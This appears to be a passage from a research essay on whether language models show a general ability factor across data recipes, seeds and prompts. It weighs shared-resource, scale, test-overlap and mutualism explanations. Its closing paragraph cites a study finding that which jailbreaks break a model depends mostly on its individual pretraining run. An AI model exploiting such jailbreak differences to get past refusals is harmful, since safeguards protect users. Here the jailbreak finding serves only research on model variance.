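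Pooling also gives more weight to recipes whose seeds vary more. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points for one recipe and 0.5 for each of the other 24, that one recipe contributes 4 of the 10 units of pooled variance, and its structure could be mistaken for the structure of all 25. Repeating the analysis with each recipe left out in turn would show whether this has happened.

PolyPythias allows a better check because it has nine degrees of freedom per size. The failed runs at the largest size and the saturation of the smaller models are reasons not to pool sizes without checking.

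The same problem arises when researchers pool checkpoints from different stages of training. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) pooled ten checkpoints to estimate how much performance on each test question varies between eight seeds of the largest PolyPythias size. They acknowledge that this assumes the variation is about the same at every stage. That assumption is doubtful because the agreement between seeds that van der Wal and colleagues measured peaks early in training and then falls.

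Haupt and colleagues' results also show that the models are weak for this purpose. They excluded 36% of 31,774 questions, mainly because the networks gave the right answer a probability below 10% or above 90%. Such questions reveal little about differences between seeds. In the remaining set, results on HellaSwag questions (choosing a plausible continuation of a passage) varied about three times as much between seeds as results on MMLU questions, after allowing for difficulty. Haupt and colleagues treat all such variation as noise, but some of it may be real differences between seeds.

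Scores near chance weaken correlations at every level, but they affect seeds more than recipes because seeds differ less. If no factor appears across seeds, the tests may just have been too hard. The text-completion format, which Magnusson and colleagues use for all ten tests, helps with this. Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks also helps, but it can introduce a factor of its own. For example, one of their metrics is the total probability a network gives to all the answer options, right and wrong. A run that is better at predicting exam-like text would score higher on this metric in every test without choosing more right answers. The right answer's share of that total is a safer measure.

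### What the rival explanations predict

At least four explanations could account for the general factor found between models:

- All tasks draw on one internal resource, and some networks have more of it.
- Some models are larger or have better training data, which raises all scores.
- The tests overlap, because they share content or an answer format.
- Abilities help each other during learning, as when better reading makes mathematics texts more useful.

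Psychologists call the last of these mutualism, and it can imitate a shared resource perfectly. Suppose that each ability ends training at its own random level plus 0.3 times the level of the other:

reading = a + 0.3 × mathematics

mathematics = b + 0.3 × reading

Suppose reading = a + 0.3 × mathematics and mathematics = b + 0.3 × reading, where a and b vary independently between runs with equal variances. Then reading = (a + 0.3b)/0.91 and mathematics = (b + 0.3a)/0.91, so the two correlate at 0.6/1.09, or 0.55. A single resource that accounts for 55% of the variance in each ability would produce the same correlation. If ten abilities all help each other equally, all their correlations are equal and a single factor reproduces them exactly, even though the runs contain no common resource.

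The explanations make different predictions when we compare levels.

| Explanation | Across data recipes | Across seeds | Across prompts to one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared resource | General factor | General factor with similar loadings, if seeds differ in the resource | General factor, if prompts affect access to the resource |
| Scale and data | General factor, if some recipes are better overall | No factor | No factor |
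| Overlapping tests | Correlations concentrated in similar tests | Same pattern, if seeds differ in what the tests share | Same pattern, where the overlap is in format |
| Abilities that help each other | General factor | General factor | No factor |

Suppose the study finds a strong factor across recipes and almost none across seeds, on tests where seeds differ reliably. Differences in data would then be the best explanation, since size doesn't vary among these runs. The result would be evidence against mutual help, because a seed's advantage in one ability should have spread to the others. However, the design couldn't rule out a shared resource whose amount depends on the data and hardly varies between seeds.

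If similar loadings appear at both levels, differences in scale and data can't be the whole explanation, because models that differ only in seed have the same scale and data. But a shared resource, abilities that help each other, and overlapping tests would explain the result about equally well. To check for overlap, the researcher could compare the correlations across seeds among tests that share a format or subject with those among tests that share neither. If only the similar tests correlate, overlap is the likely cause.

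Distinguishing mutual help from a shared resource requires checkpoints. If abilities help each other, seeds that are ahead in reading at step 50,000 should later gain more in mathematics than seeds with the same mathematics score but a lower reading score at that step. A shared resource can produce the same pattern when the mathematics score is noisy, because the reading score then adds information about the resource and helps to predict later mathematics. The test is therefore useful only with very reliable scores, and it must also account for growth that all seeds share.

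A common factor across prompts would be the hardest result to interpret. Mutual help occurs during training, so it would not explain such a factor when the weights are already fixed. The factor would point to something shared at the time of answering, but that might just be the network's ability to follow the format. Finding no common factor would tell us little about the other levels, since a resource stored in fixed weights may be equally available under every prompt.

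None of the four explanations predicts strong negative correlations across seeds. If seeds that do better at reading reliably do worse at mathematics, the likely cause is competition for the network's limited capacity. Comparing different models would hide such competition, because bigger models have more capacity for everything.

### The closest evidence

The evidence on scale is the strongest, though it comes from different models. Kearns correlated 19 reasoning tasks over 4,395 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.64. After subtracting the score that each model's size predicts, the average fell to 0.48. Scale therefore accounts for part of the shared variation, and probably for more than this drop, because the number of weights is a rough measure of scale that leaves out the amount of training data.

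*CogBattery* (2026) finds a similar link with tests adapted from human psychology. Across 54 models, the first principal component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of weights, and at 0.84 within families of models. That component captured 39% of the variance, far less than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found on standard benchmarks. A wider choice of tests seems to make the general factor smaller, as the overlap explanation predicts, but the two studies also used different samples and methods.

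Other evidence on overlap is mixed. Haznitrama and colleagues think that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds that GPQA and MMLU-Pro correlate even after accounting for the general factor, probably because both depend on knowledge. Ilić and Gignac give another reason for strong correlations between models. The tests are very reliable (a median of 0.97), so noise hardly weakens the correlations. Grouping the *CogBattery* tests by response format didn't reliably improve the analysis, which is evidence against overlap.

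*CogBattery* also bears on whether models have a counterpart to a resource that people use across tasks. Working-memory tests correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 across the models, even though the models' scores were highly reliable (at least 0.97). Researchers usually attribute such correlations in people to a common resource. The models don't appear to differ in any equivalent resource that affects these tests. As with seeds, the result can't show whether each network uses such a resource internally.

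The evidence across seeds is thinner. The correlations among four tests at the smaller PolyPythias sizes are hard to explain by scale or data, because seeds of the same size don't differ in either. They are consistent with a shared resource, mutual help, overlap or the uneven saturation of small models. Scores on most pairs of tests hardly correlated across 1,000 seeds of the ImageNet classifiers, which is evidence against mutual help in image recognition, though the tests all measure one kind of task. No study appears to have tested mutual help directly in seeds of a language model.

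In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that which requests a DataDecide model refuses depends more on its individual pretraining run than on its data recipe. This doesn't show that the same is true of ability scores. It also doesn't show how many ability factors there are, because runs with distinctive patterns of refusal could have one factor across their abilities, several or none.
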